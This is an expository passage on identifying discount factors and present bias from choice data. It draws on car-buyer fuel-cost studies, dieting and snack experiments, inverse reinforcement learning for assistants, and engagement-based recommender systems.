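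buying the durable car: 8 − 0.5 × 20 = −2

buying the cheap car: 6.8 − 0.5 × 12 = 0.8

The true rewards are −10 for the durable car and −4 for the cheap one, but both versions predict that she buys the durable car 77 per cent of the time. If −10 and −4 are the prices, an observer with the wrong γ will conclude that buying gives her 8 units of pleasure for the durable car and 4.8 for the cheap one. A patient person who gets no immediate pleasure from the purchase therefore makes the same choices as an impatient person who loves having a new car.

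For any other γ, the inferred immediate reward of the durable car minus that of the cheap one is 1.2 − 8γ, which is positive when γ is below 0.15 and negative when it is above. Which car she seems to prefer on the day therefore depends on the observer's guess about her patience.

The guess about γ matters when future rewards change. Suppose the government announces a fuel tax that will take 2 off next period's reward from driving the heavy, durable car and will hardly affect the cheap one. With γ = 0.9, the gap in action value falls by 1.8 to −0.6, and she buys the durable car 35 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.5, the gap falls by only 1, to 0.2, and she buys it 55 per cent of the time. Officials cannot predict the tax's effect on sales from last year's records.

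### Every discount factor fits the records

Fixing the reward of an anchor action determines the reward function for a given γ, but it does not determine γ itself. Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives a version of the argument that also shows where more evidence could help.

Let the anchor be buying nothing this month, with an immediate reward of zero. Write π(0|s) for the probability that people in state s buy nothing, and m(s) for −log π(0|s). If people in some state nearly always buy nothing, m(s) is close to 0. If they buy nothing only one time in ten, m(s) is 2.3, because they usually have something better to do. Under the softmax rule, log π(0|s) is Q(s,0) − V(s), and Q(s,0) consists only of anticipated value because the anchor's reward is zero. Therefore

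V(s) = m(s) + γ E[V(s')]

where the average runs over the states that may follow buying nothing. For any γ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason that Bellman's equation has. An observer who picks a γ can thus compute the value of every state from the choice frequencies.

Now take another action a, such as buying a car. Let D(s) be the average V after buying the car minus the average V after buying nothing. D(s) measures how much better the person's prospects are if they buy. The softmax rule gives

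log π(a|s) − log π(0|s) = r(s,a) + γ D(s)

The left side comes from the records, and the observer has just computed D(s), so r(s,a) follows by subtraction. These steps work for both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. Each discount factor yields its own reward function, and each pair fits the records perfectly.

Researchers usually respond by fixing γ at some plausible value, such as 0.95, or by assuming a formula for the reward, as Rust did. Abbring and Daljord object that neither choice usually has much economic justification. They also cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang about models that assume a formula for the reward. If the observer places only some mild conditions on the unseen influences, instead of assuming a particular distribution such as the Gumbel, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits again.

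### Equal rewards and different prospects

The fuel tax suggests a way to estimate γ. Suppose the dealer has branches in two similar towns and charges the same prices in both, but only the second town will have the tax. Buying the durable car gives the same immediate reward in either town, but its prospects are worse by 2 in the second. If buyers there choose it 35 per cent of the time, the gap has fallen by 1.8, so γ must be 1.8/2 = 0.9. If they choose it 55 per cent of the time, γ must be 0.5. This method relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some circumstance, here the coming tax, changes people's prospects but not their immediate reward.

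Economists had used this idea informally for years. Abbring and Daljord mention studies of green technology, including a 2019 study by Olivier De Groote and Frank Verboven, that infer discount factors from how firms and households respond to regulation that affects their later expenses but not their present ones. They also give an example from American prescription drug insurance. Patients in one plan paid 25 per cent of the cost of their drugs while the total cost for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost until the total reached $5,726. A patient pays the same for a prescription at a total of $1,000 as at $2,400, but a patient at $2,400 is about to lose the subsidy. A forward-looking patient would start cutting back before reaching $2,510, especially late in the year, while a myopic one would cut back only after passing it.

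The restriction can easily fail. Patients who have already spent $2,400 may be sicker than those who have spent $1,000 and so get more immediate benefit from the next prescription. The observer would then mistake their greater need for a lack of foresight.

In the two towns, the observer had to know that the tax would make driving worse by exactly 2. Owners in that example have nothing left to choose, so the figure had to come from outside. Where people go on choosing, later choices can supply it, through the values computed from m(s). Take two states, s₁ and s₂, in which action a has the same immediate reward. Writing the equation for the choice frequencies in both states and subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

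(log-odds of a in s₁) − (log-odds of a in s₂) = γ × (D(s₁) − D(s₂))

The log-odds are log π(a|s) − log π(0|s). Abbring and Daljord call the equation a moment condition, and γ is its only unknown. The left side measures how strongly choices respond to the change in prospects, and the right side measures how much the prospects differ, weighted by how much the person cares about them.

### Why the answer may not be unique

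The equation can have more than one solution because γ appears twice on the right side, once in front and again inside D, since the values of the later states also depend on how patient the person is. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two actions. In the two states with equal rewards, people take the action 50 and 49 per cent of the time, so the left side is 0.04. Two discount factors satisfy the equation, 0.34 and 0.95. With γ = 0.34, the prospects differ by about 0.12. With γ = 0.95, they differ by only about 0.04, because later consequences count for more and cancel most of the difference, so the product is 0.04 in both cases. The same choices could therefore come from people who care little about a large difference in prospects or from people who care a lot about a small one.

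Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from values very close to 1, only a finite number of discount factors can satisfy the restriction, provided that choices respond to the change in state or that the prospects would matter to someone with a very small γ. In some problems, such as engine replacement, only one can. Replacing an engine sets a bus's mileage to zero whatever it was before, so with replacement as the anchor, V(s) is m(s) plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, leaving γ only as a multiplier, so the observer can find it by dividing one known number by another. To use this method on Zurcher's records, though, the observer would need two mileages at which running costs were the same. Abbring and Daljord think this assumption is questionable for his buses, and the observer could not confirm it from the records.

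A second exclusion restriction can also remove the false answer. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the first condition allows 0.17 and 0.90 and the second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so the true value must be 0.90. This works well with unlimited data. But when they changed the choice probabilities so slightly that the probabilities stayed the same to two decimals, the first condition gave 0.16 and 0.91 and the second gave 0.25 and 0.68. No value satisfied both, and the two conditions came closest to agreeing at the low end, far from the true value. Abbring and Daljord recommend reporting every value that the data cannot reject. In this case those values are 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91, so the data show only that people are either very impatient or fairly patient.

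An exclusion restriction also makes the model testable, because there may be no discount factor that fits the observed choices, whereas the model without a restriction can fit any choices. If people take the action 48 per cent of the time in the second state of the first example, instead of 49, the left side rises from 0.04 to 0.08, and no γ from 0 up to 1 produces so large a response. An observer who saw these frequencies in a large sample would have to give up one of the assumptions. However, a false restriction can still have a solution, in which case the observer gets a wrong discount factor and the perfect fit gives no sign of the error.

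### Using the price of petrol

Most of the evidence on whether car buyers look ahead comes from fuel costs. Comparing the prices of cars with different fuel economy doesn't show how much buyers value saving fuel, because efficient cars differ in other ways that people care about. *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox* (Allcott and Wozny, 2012) shows that average list prices in the United States fall from about $30,000 for cars that get 15 miles per gallon to about $11,000 for those that get 30. Buyers pay more for the less efficient cars because they like size and power, which use more fuel, not because they dislike saving fuel.

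Changes in the petrol price avoid this problem. When petrol becomes more expensive, a given car costs more to run, but its seats and engine stay the same. The petrol price therefore serves as an exclusion restriction. Car prices and fuel bills are also both in dollars, so researchers can compare them directly without estimating a whole reward function.

Suppose two cars each travel 12,000 miles a year for ten years, one at 20 miles per gallon and the other at 30. They use 600 and 400 gallons a year. If petrol goes up by $1 a gallon, the difference in their annual fuel costs grows by $200. At a discount rate of 6 per cent a year, which corresponds to an annual γ of 0.943, ten such payments are worth about $1,470 today. A buyer who counts fuel costs in full will want the price of the less efficient car to fall by that amount relative to the other.

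Suppose the price changes by only $1,000. Economists would infer a discount rate of 15 per cent, because ten annual payments of $200 are worth about $1,000 at that rate. But the buyer may instead discount at 6 per cent and expect to drive only about 8,200 miles a year, expect petrol to return to its old price after six years, or pay only two-thirds as much attention to the fuel bill as to the sticker price. Allcott and Wozny say that nobody can distinguish discount rates, beliefs, time horizons and inattention in their data, or in many other datasets. They therefore prefer to say that buyers "undervalue" fuel costs and leave the reason open.

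### Two studies of the same decade

Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, studied every new and used car sale at about a fifth of American new-car dealers between January 1999 and June 2008, when the average monthly petrol price ranged from about $1 to $4 a gallon. When petrol rose by $1, the price of the most efficient quarter of cars rose relative to that of the least efficient quarter by $1,945 on the used market but only $354 on the new market. New-car sales shifted substantially instead, with the efficient quarter's market share rising by 21 per cent and the inefficient quarter's falling by 27 per cent.

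The used-car figure is easier to interpret. The number of five-year-old cars in the country can't change much when petrol prices rise, so a change in what buyers will pay shows up in the price. But manufacturers can build more small cars, so part of the change in demand for new cars shows up in sales. To convert that change in sales into dollars, Busse and colleagues had to assume how sensitive buyers are to car prices. They used elasticities from −2 to −5, where −2 means that a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by 2 per cent.

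They also had to assume how far people drive and how long cars last. They took survival rates from the US road safety agency and tried three sources for mileage: the agency's own figures, odometer readings from used cars sold at the dealers, and readings from customers' trade-ins. They assumed that buyers expect the price of petrol to stay constant after adjusting for inflation. The table gives the implied annual discount rates, in per cent, for the comparison between the most and least fuel-efficient quarters of cars.

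| Market and assumed elasticity | Agency mileage | Mileage of used cars sold | Mileage of trade-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | 11.8 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| New cars, −2 | −4.0 | −6.8 | −6.2 |
| New cars, −3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| New cars, −4 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| New cars, −5 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

A negative rate means that buyers paid more for better fuel economy than they would save on fuel. Changing only the mileage data moves the used-car rate from 4.4 to 11.8 per cent, and other comparisons between quarters give rates of up to 20.9 per cent. Busse and colleagues compared these rates with the interest rates customers paid on car loans. After inflation, the middle 80 per cent of borrowers paid between −0.9 and 9.0 per cent on new-car loans, which manufacturers sometimes subsidise, and between 2.8 and 16.9 per cent on used-car loans. They concluded that there was little evidence of myopia.

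Allcott and Wozny studied the same ten years and reached the opposite conclusion. They had 86 million transactions from dealers and from wholesale auctions, where rental companies and manufacturers sell used cars to dealers. For every model at every age, they computed the fuel cost over the rest of its life from expected mileage, fuel economy, the probability that the car survives each year, and a forecast of petrol prices. They then tracked each model's price from month to month and measured how much it moved when that fuel cost changed. They estimated that buyers treat a dollar of discounted fuel cost like 76 cents on the purchase price, which implies a discount rate of just under 15 per cent. The published version (Allcott and Wozny, 2014) also reports 76 cents.

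They took mileage from a national survey in which about 25,000 vehicles had two odometer readings some months apart. They calculated survival rates from registrations, with a maximum life of 25 years. Their main estimate assumes that buyers expect the fuel prices implied by oil futures. They also tried the current price and the average forecast from a consumer survey about petrol prices.

### How far the assumptions explain the disagreement

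Different assumptions about future fuel prices do not explain why the two studies disagree. For most of the period, the futures market expected oil to get cheaper, so a buyer who shared that expectation would respond less to a high pump price than one who expected the price to last. Assuming that people expect the current price to continue therefore makes them look more myopic, as both teams point out. But Busse and colleagues made that assumption and found little myopia, while Allcott and Wozny used futures prices and found undervaluation. If both had used the same forecast, their estimates would probably have been further apart.

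The two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions, however. Allcott and Wozny took the other study's results that rest on assumptions most like their own, those for used cars with the agency's mileage, and averaged the three comparisons between quarters. The average is 13 per cent, and their own figure is just under 15. The teams disagree mainly about what to compare such a rate with. Allcott and Wozny use 6 per cent, an average of the interest rate on used-car loans (6.9 per cent after inflation) and the long-run return on shares (5.8 per cent). They include the return on shares because most buyers of used cars pay cash. Busse and colleagues use the whole range of loan rates, which includes 13 per cent. The benchmark is uncertain. Allcott and Wozny note that dealers reported an average loan rate of 8.9 per cent, while adjusting for the riskiness of shares could bring the return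 on savings down to 1.6 per cent.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the age of the cars. Allcott and Wozny found that prices of cars aged 11 to 15 years hardly responded to petrol prices, while prices of fairly new used cars adjusted much more fully. The median used car in the other study was four years old. A single discount factor can't explain why buyers of old cars largely ignore fuel costs, unless the least patient people all buy old cars. These buyers may well be poorer and pay more to borrow, but they may also not work out what the fuel will cost.

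Timing also makes it hard to infer buyers' patience from these responses. Car prices reacted to petrol prices with a delay of up to six months, which Allcott and Wozny attribute to news spreading slowly. A researcher who looked only at the same month would find almost no response and might wrongly call buyers myopic. According to Busse and colleagues, earlier work by Lutz Kilian and Eric Sims found that used-car prices responded almost fully to rises in the petrol price but very little to falls. No discount factor can explain this difference, because any discount factor gives the same weight to a dollar saved next year as to a dollar lost next year. However, Kilian and Sims took their prices from published guides, and Allcott and Wozny warn that the analysts who compile such guides may be slow to update them.

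### When the fuel rating changes

A third study, Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem's *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (2019), used a different source of variation, a restatement of official fuel-economy ratings that affected 1.6 million vehicles. The ratings changed while the cars stayed the same, so the exclusion restriction is very clean for a car market. They estimated that buyers treat a dollar of discounted fuel cost like only 16 to 39 cents of purchase price. The published version (Gillingham et al., 2021) also concludes that consumers act myopically.

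Impatience alone is unlikely to explain this. In the ten-year example above, with 6 per cent as the benchmark, a weight of 39 cents on the dollar would mean a discount rate of about 33 per cent a year, and 16 cents would mean about 85 per cent. Hardly any of the borrowers in the dealers' records paid more than 17 per cent interest after inflation. If people were so impatient, they should also have ignored the price of petrol, since both changes affect the same future fuel bill. But used-car buyers in the earlier studies gave the petrol price at least two or three times as much weight.

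A more likely explanation is that people notice changes in petrol prices more than corrected ratings. Petrol stations display their prices in large figures by the road, and drivers pay them every week. A corrected rating affects only buyers who look at it, believe it and work out what it means in dollars. Gillingham and colleagues also measured the short-run effect on the market, and the delay Allcott and Wozny found for petrol prices suggests that more of a response could come later. Converting the new ratings into dollars requires assumptions about mileage, car lifetimes and fuel prices, but mileage alone would explain the low weight only if buyers expected to drive well under half as far as the researchers assumed.

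The ratings study is strong evidence that buyers did not fully account for the fuel costs of those cars. It is much weaker evidence about γ, because a clean exclusion restriction isolates the response to future costs only if people know that those costs have changed. Abbring and Daljord's method also requires this knowledge, since it assumes rational expectations.

### Fuel-economy standards

These estimates matter for the choice between fuel-economy standards and a fuel tax. American standards require manufacturers to reach a minimum average fuel economy across the new cars they sell. Economists have generally preferred a tax, which also gives people a reason to drive less. Allcott and Wozny cite an estimate by Mark Jacobsen that the standards cost $222 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, compared with $92 for a tax that saves the same amount of petrol. That comparison assumes buyers already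 choose the cars that are best for them. If buyers undervalue fuel costs, the standards also push them towards cars they would be glad to own.

The US government relied on this argument. According to Allcott and Wozny, its analysis of the standards for 2011 to 2015 counted about $15 billion a year in net benefits to consumers who undervalue fuel economy. Analyses of later standards, in 2012 and 2016, also found that fuel savings alone exceeded the costs. Allcott and Wozny calculate that buyers with an implied discount rate of 15 per cent disregard about a quarter of the cost of fuel. By comparison, the official estimate of the time put the climate damage from a gallon of petrol at 18 cents, about 5 per cent of the pump price.

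Whether a fuel-economy rule helps consumers depends on why they give little weight to future fuel savings. For a buyer who has no money saved and pays 15 per cent on a loan, saving $200 a year on fuel for ten years is worth only about $1,000 today. A rule that makes her spend an extra $1,400 on a more efficient car leaves her worse off. Another buyer could borrow at 6 per cent but never thought about fuel. The rule leaves him better off, because those fuel savings are worth about $1,470 to him today. Without the rule, both would have turned down the efficient car at that price, so the regulator can't tell from their purchases which of them the rule would help.

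## Healthy meals and preferences that change with delay

Ordering a salad does not show whether a person likes the taste or is thinking of their health. Researchers can find out more by asking people to rate foods for taste and health separately before they choose.

### Rating taste and health before choosing

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, studied people who said they were dieting. Participants rated 50 foods in a brain scanner, once for taste and once for health. The researchers then asked each participant to choose between a food they had rated neutral on both and each of the other foods. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes", and the researchers carried out one of each participant's choices, drawn at random.

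The taste and health ratings help because the two don't always go together. Someone who eats salad for its taste will also accept tasty crisps, while someone who eats it for health will refuse them. From choices across 50 foods, an observer can estimate how much weight a person gives each rating. Hare and colleagues classed 19 participants as self-controllers, who used both ratings and rejected most foods they found tasty but unhealthy. Another 18 chose by taste alone.

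This contrast arises partly because the researchers sorted people into the two groups by their choices. One criterion was that health ratings had to affect a self-controller's choices more than taste ratings did. In the brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose with how much participants wanted a food. In self-controllers it rose with both health and taste ratings, and in the others only with taste ratings. This adds some evidence, but less than it may seem, because a region that tracks what people want should reflect health in people who choose by health.

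Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands, having registered their plan in advance. Only six participants met the original definition of a self-controller. The recruits may have been less successful dieters than the original participants, since only six had recently lost weight or kept it off, as the original participants had. The researchers had planned for a shortage of self-controllers and used a looser definition, which counted anyone who resisted temptation in at least half of the relevant choices. The 15 people who met it accepted 19 per cent of the tasty but unhealthy foods, compared with 73 per cent among the other 65. The study replicated the ventromedial result but found no strong support for the original study's claim that a second region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, has a special role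 in self-control.

The replication also ruled out the explanation that the groups differed because they had different beliefs about which foods were healthy. The two groups' average health ratings for each food were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.99, and their average taste ratings were correlated at 0.91. The people who ate the crisps knew as well as the others that crisps are unhealthy, but gave that knowledge less weight.

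A person may put a low weight on health because they discount the future heavily, care little about health, or doubt that one packet of crisps makes any difference. Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*, came a little closer to anticipated value by asking 41 students about each food's long-term effect on health. But this rating still leaves out how much the person eating the food values better health. Some of the weight on health may also reflect an immediate reward, since some people feel virtuous the moment they order a salad. Rating taste and health separately therefore separates immediate reward from anticipated value only if taste is the only immediate reward and health matters only later.

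### Choosing for today and for next week

So far, each person has had one weight for the future. But many people plan to eat salad next week and then order a burger when next week comes.

Suppose the salad gives 2 now and 8 later, and the burger gives 6 now and 0 later. The person does not discount in the ordinary way, so γ is 1, but multiplies everything that is not immediate by β = 0.4. Economists call this extra penalty present bias. Choosing for today, the person compares

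salad: 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2

burger: 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

and has the burger. Choosing for next week, the person finds that none of the rewards are immediate, so β applies to them all:

salad: 0.4 × (2 + 8) = 4

burger: 0.4 × (6 + 0) = 2.4

Now the salad wins. The meals and their rewards are the same, and only the time of choosing has changed.

A person who discounts exponentially, using the same factor γ for every period of delay, cannot reverse their preference in this way if the rewards stay fixed. Today, the difference in value between the salad and the burger is (2 + 8γ) − 6, or 8γ − 4. Moving both meals n periods into the future multiplies this difference by γ to the power n, which shrinks it but cannot change its sign. The person therefore chooses the salad at both times if γ is above 0.5 and the burger at both times if γ is below 0.5.

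An observer who assumes exponential discounting will therefore estimate different values of γ from different records of the same person's choices. Suppose the observer knows the rewards and infers differences in action value from choice frequencies. The burger's lead of 0.8 in the canteen today implies a γ of 0.4, which makes the person seem impatient. In orders placed one period ahead, the salad leads by 1.6, which implies a γ of about 0.76 and makes the person seem fairly patient.

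Present bias gives rewards one, two and three periods away the weights βγ, βγ² and βγ³. David Laibson popularized this model in economics in 1997. Psychologists often use hyperbolic discounting instead, which gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. In both models, delaying a reward from now to the next period reduces its weight more than an equal delay further in the future. In an example from Richard Thaler, someone would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but would wait a year and a day for two apples rather than take one in a year.

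### Snacks in Amsterdam and groceries in two cities

In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published an experiment with about 200 office workers in Amsterdam. The workers chose a healthy or an unhealthy snack to receive a week later. When the researchers brought the snacks, they let the workers choose again. Among workers who made both choices just after lunch, 26 per cent picked an unhealthy snack in advance, and 70 per cent picked one on the day.

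Random variation in the choices does not easily explain this fall without present bias. Under the softmax rule, delay shrinks the gap in value that an exponential discounter sees between the snacks, which moves the choice closer to an even split. Someone who would almost certainly take the chocolate today would still choose it at least half the time for a later date. No person's chance of choosing it can therefore fall by more than half, and neither can a group's share. The fall from 70 to 26 per cent is larger than that, although with about 50 people in each group the margin is not wide.

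The experiment also varied hunger by approaching people either after lunch or late in the afternoon. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack a week in advance.

| When they chose | Snack due late in the afternoon | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the afternoon, hungry | 78 | 42 |
| After lunch, not hungry | 56 | 26 |

People reasonably expected to want something more filling at a hungry time of day. But their choices also depended on how hungry they were when choosing, even though that hunger would have passed long before the snack arrived. An observer who compared an advance order placed after lunch with a choice made late in the afternoon would mistake some of the effect of current hunger for present bias.

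Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger found similar reversals with groceries in a 2020 study of two home-delivery programmes in American neighbourhoods with few food shops. Customers chose food in advance and could change their selection on delivery. Many did, and the researchers describe the inconsistency as substantial. They then offered customers the chance to commit to their advance choices. About half accepted, and these tended to be customers who had already been more consistent.

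### Whether people foresee the reversal

Whether someone wants to commit depends on what they expect to choose later. In the lunch example, a naive person, who does not foresee the reversal, would give up nothing to make next week's salad order binding, because they expect to choose the salad anyway. A sophisticated person, who foresees switching to the burger, would give up as much as 1.6 today to prevent it. The grocery results suggest that the customers with the largest reversals were often the least aware of them, so an observer can't assume that people who refuse a commitment have consistent preferences.

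Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show with a gym membership how much the difference matters for behaviour. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period −16, and enjoying the results in the period after that 30. Going home gives 0 at any point. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

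−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has paid and is standing in the gym, exercising is immediate and the results are one period away:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

When the time comes to exercise, they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. For anyone who discounts exponentially, the three types behave identically.

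An observer who assumed consistent preferences would misread two of these people. The sophisticated person, who never joins, would seem to have no interest in fitness. The naive person pays for a membership but doesn't use it, so the observer would have to conclude that they value the membership itself.

The behavior of real gym members also has more than one possible explanation. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier reported in 2006 that people on a monthly contract of over $70 went about 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They may have naively expected to go more often, or they may have known themselves well and chosen a contract that made each extra visit free to help themselves go.

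### Finding β in ordinary records

Most records do not contain matched pairs of advance and immediate choices, so economists have asked whether β can be identified from ordinary dynamic discrete choice data, where people choose only for the present. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first extend the negative result about discount factors. Even with an anchor action whose reward is fixed, every combination of β and γ has its own reward function that fits the choices perfectly.

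They then add exclusion restrictions, like the coming fuel tax in the car example. With two unknowns instead of one, the observer needs at least two restrictions and records covering at least three periods.

The third period makes it possible to learn about γ separately from β. In the second of three periods, a person weighs the present against a single later period, which has the weight βγ, so the way their choices respond to their prospects reveals only that product. In the first period, the person looks ahead to two later periods, with the weights βγ and βγ². The second weight is γ times the first, so these choices contain some information about γ on its own. Abbring and colleagues have to assume that people are sophisticated, because what someone does in the first period depends on what they expect to do in the second.

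In practice this information is weak. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making choices over three periods, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. They recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. When they used 100 data sets of simulated choices instead, the estimates spread out along the curve βγ = 0.4. That curve also contains β = 0.5 with γ = 0.8, which describes a much more patient person with a much worse self-control problem. A model without present bias, fitted to the same kind of data, gave γ = 0.40.

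This casts doubt on some estimates of patience. Abbring and colleagues cite a study of American households buying margarine, which assumed exponential discounting and found a weekly γ of 0.41. Taken literally, this means a benefit four weeks away would count for less than 3 per cent of the same benefit today. But the estimate might mostly reflect β, in which case these households would treat next week and the week after almost alike. Abbring and colleagues set out to test this on the same purchases, but the manuscript made public in July 2025 omits the results because the data were no longer accessible and had not been cleared for release.

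*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) instead uses changes in behaviour as a final period approaches, the same evidence that earlier determined the reward when γ was known. Tsubota proves that these changes can uniquely determine β, γ and the reward function if rewards stay constant, people know what follows their actions, and the observer knows enough pairs of situations with equal immediate reward. The result again applies to sophisticated people. With J possible states, the records must cover at least 3J − 1 periods, so five states require 14 periods. If people make the decision once a year, their tastes must stay the same for 14 years.

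The estimates remain imprecise even when all the assumptions hold. In simulations with 10,000 people over 16 periods, a true β of 0.85 and a true γ of 0.9, the standard errors were about 0.20 for β and 0.15 for γ. A β estimate of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.20 is compatible with no present bias. The standard errors for the two parameters of the reward function were much smaller, about 0.01 or less, but Tsubota had assumed that the function was linear.

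Neither method can measure how naive people are because, as Tsubota explains, naivety concerns the choices people expect to make, and the records contain only the choices they did make. Abbring and colleagues conclude that economists should look directly for reversals and for demand for commitment, as laboratory researchers do. In the grocery study, however, commitment appealed most to people who had little need of it, which suggests that demand for commitment is limited as evidence.

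### The right reward but the wrong meal

Skalse and Abate ask what an AI system could learn from a person's behaviour if it knew exactly how that person discounts the future and whether they are naive or sophisticated. They assume that people choose actions by a softmax rule, with action values that account for their changing preferences. They also assume that every task ends within a limited number of steps, because under hyperbolic discounting the sum of future rewards can otherwise be infinite.

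Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated people, the rewards that fit the behaviour are related by a version of potential shaping. In this version, though, no simple formula turns one fitting reward into another, and the observer has to construct the new reward backwards from the end of the task. They do not have a matching result for resolute people, whose choice in a given state can depend on when they reached it.

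Their second result, which is more worrying for a system meant to help, concerns using the inferred reward with a different discount function from the person's own. Unless the two functions give the next period the same weight relative to the present, for every reward there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but leads to different behaviour under the second function. This holds in any task where at least one action affects where the person goes next, other than by ending the task.

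The lunch example shows how this happens. An assistant has watched the person choose today's lunch many times and knows that β is 0.4. Two of the rewards that fit are these:

| | Salad now | Salad later | Burger now | Burger later | Total without β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | salad 10, burger 6 |
| Rival reward | 5.2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | salad 5.2, burger 6 |

With β = 0.4, the true reward and the rival both give action values of 5.2 for the salad and 6 for the burger, so they predict the same lunches. If the assistant only has to order what the person would order, it can use either. But if it treats present bias as a weakness and plans without it, it should order the salad under the true reward and the burger under the rival. It can't determine which to order from the record of lunches, even though it knows β and has unlimited data.

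An assistant runs into the same trouble with exponential discounters if it plans with a different γ from theirs. It can avoid this by using their γ, and the resulting plan will still suit them next week. But a plan that suits present-biased people today may not suit them tomorrow, so any consistent long-term plan has to depart from their own discounting at some point.

The theorem shows that a bad rival always exists, but it does not establish how large the mistake would be or how likely an algorithm is to make it. It also covers only choices of the kind the system has observed, and orders for next week would give the assistant more information. The rival reward includes no later rewards, so it predicts that the person will order the burger for next week too. When they order the salad instead, the assistant can reject the rival if the rewards have not changed between the two choices.

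### Which preference should an assistant serve?

Suppose the person tells an assistant on Sunday to order salads all week, then asks for a burger at noon on Wednesday. Economists often judge such cases by the person's preferences without β, and by that standard the salad is better by 4. One reason for using this standard is that the person almost always agrees with it. On Sunday they want salad on Wednesday, and on Thursday they will wish they had eaten it. They disagree only at Wednesday lunchtime, and even then they prefer the burger by only 0.8. If they asked the assistant to hold them to the plan because they knew they would be tempted on Wednesday, ordering the burger would defeat the purpose of the request.

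On the other hand, the person at noon on Wednesday is the one who has to eat the salad. They may also know something they didn't know on Sunday, perhaps that they have skipped breakfast or had a miserable morning. In that case the rewards have changed and there is no present bias to correct. Choosing the salad in advance is also easy, because the person choosing doesn't have to give up the burger yet. Advance choices can also be distorted by how people feel when they make them. In Amsterdam, people who were hungry when they chose ordered more unhealthy snacks for a week later than people who had just eaten.

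One compromise is to let people decide whether their plans should bind them. This respects both the advance and the immediate choice, but it may not change much. Sadoff and colleagues judged welfare by the advance choices, by the immediate choices, and by only those choices that did not conflict. Under all three measures, merely offering commitment had limited effects, as one would expect if the people who reverse their choices most see little need for it.

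The case for an assistant holding to the plan is probably strongest when the person explicitly asked it to, has regretted similar reversals before, and can still overrule the assistant with a little effort. The case is much weaker when the assistant has inferred the long-term preference from behaviour, because the rival reward in the table might be the true one, and the assistant would then be refusing a burger to someone who prefers burgers.

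### What engagement data leave out

Recommendation systems face this choice on a large scale, usually with records only of immediate engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan analyse a platform whose operators sincerely want to make users happy but have only these data. In their model, an impulsive part of the user sometimes decides to watch another item without considering whether it is worth the time. A reflective part makes the other decisions, including whether to use the platform at all.

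In a simple example, each video takes time that a user values at 1. The first video is the one she came for and is worth 3 to her, while each later one is worth 0.5. She therefore gains 2 from the first video and loses 0.5 on each later one. After each video, there is some chance that she keeps watching on impulse. Otherwise, she reflects and leaves.

| Chance that impulse keeps her watching | Average videos per visit | Average net value of a visit |
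|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | −2.5 |

If the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, she gets only a third as much out of each visit. But her average visit grows from two videos to four, so the platform concludes that she likes the new selection. Once the chance that she continues after each video passes 80 per cent, visits are bad for her on average, and she will delete the app if she is sophisticated. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this pattern, in which engagement rises steadily until users suddenly quit. If she is naive, she will keep coming back for ten videos at a time, and the platform will wrongly count her among its most satisfied users.

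Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform made each later video worth 1.5, she would gain 0.5 from every one and would stay because she wanted to. Viewing time goes up in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether more engagement means more welfare depends on which features of the content the platform changes to increase engagement. How often she opens the app is better evidence of her welfare than how long she stays, because her reflective part decides whether to open it. But this evidence is reliable only if she foresees what will happen once she starts watching.

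In 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues published an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm that compared engagement with what users said they wanted. They showed users posts the algorithm had selected for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, the selected posts were less angry and hostile, but may also have included more that users already agreed with.

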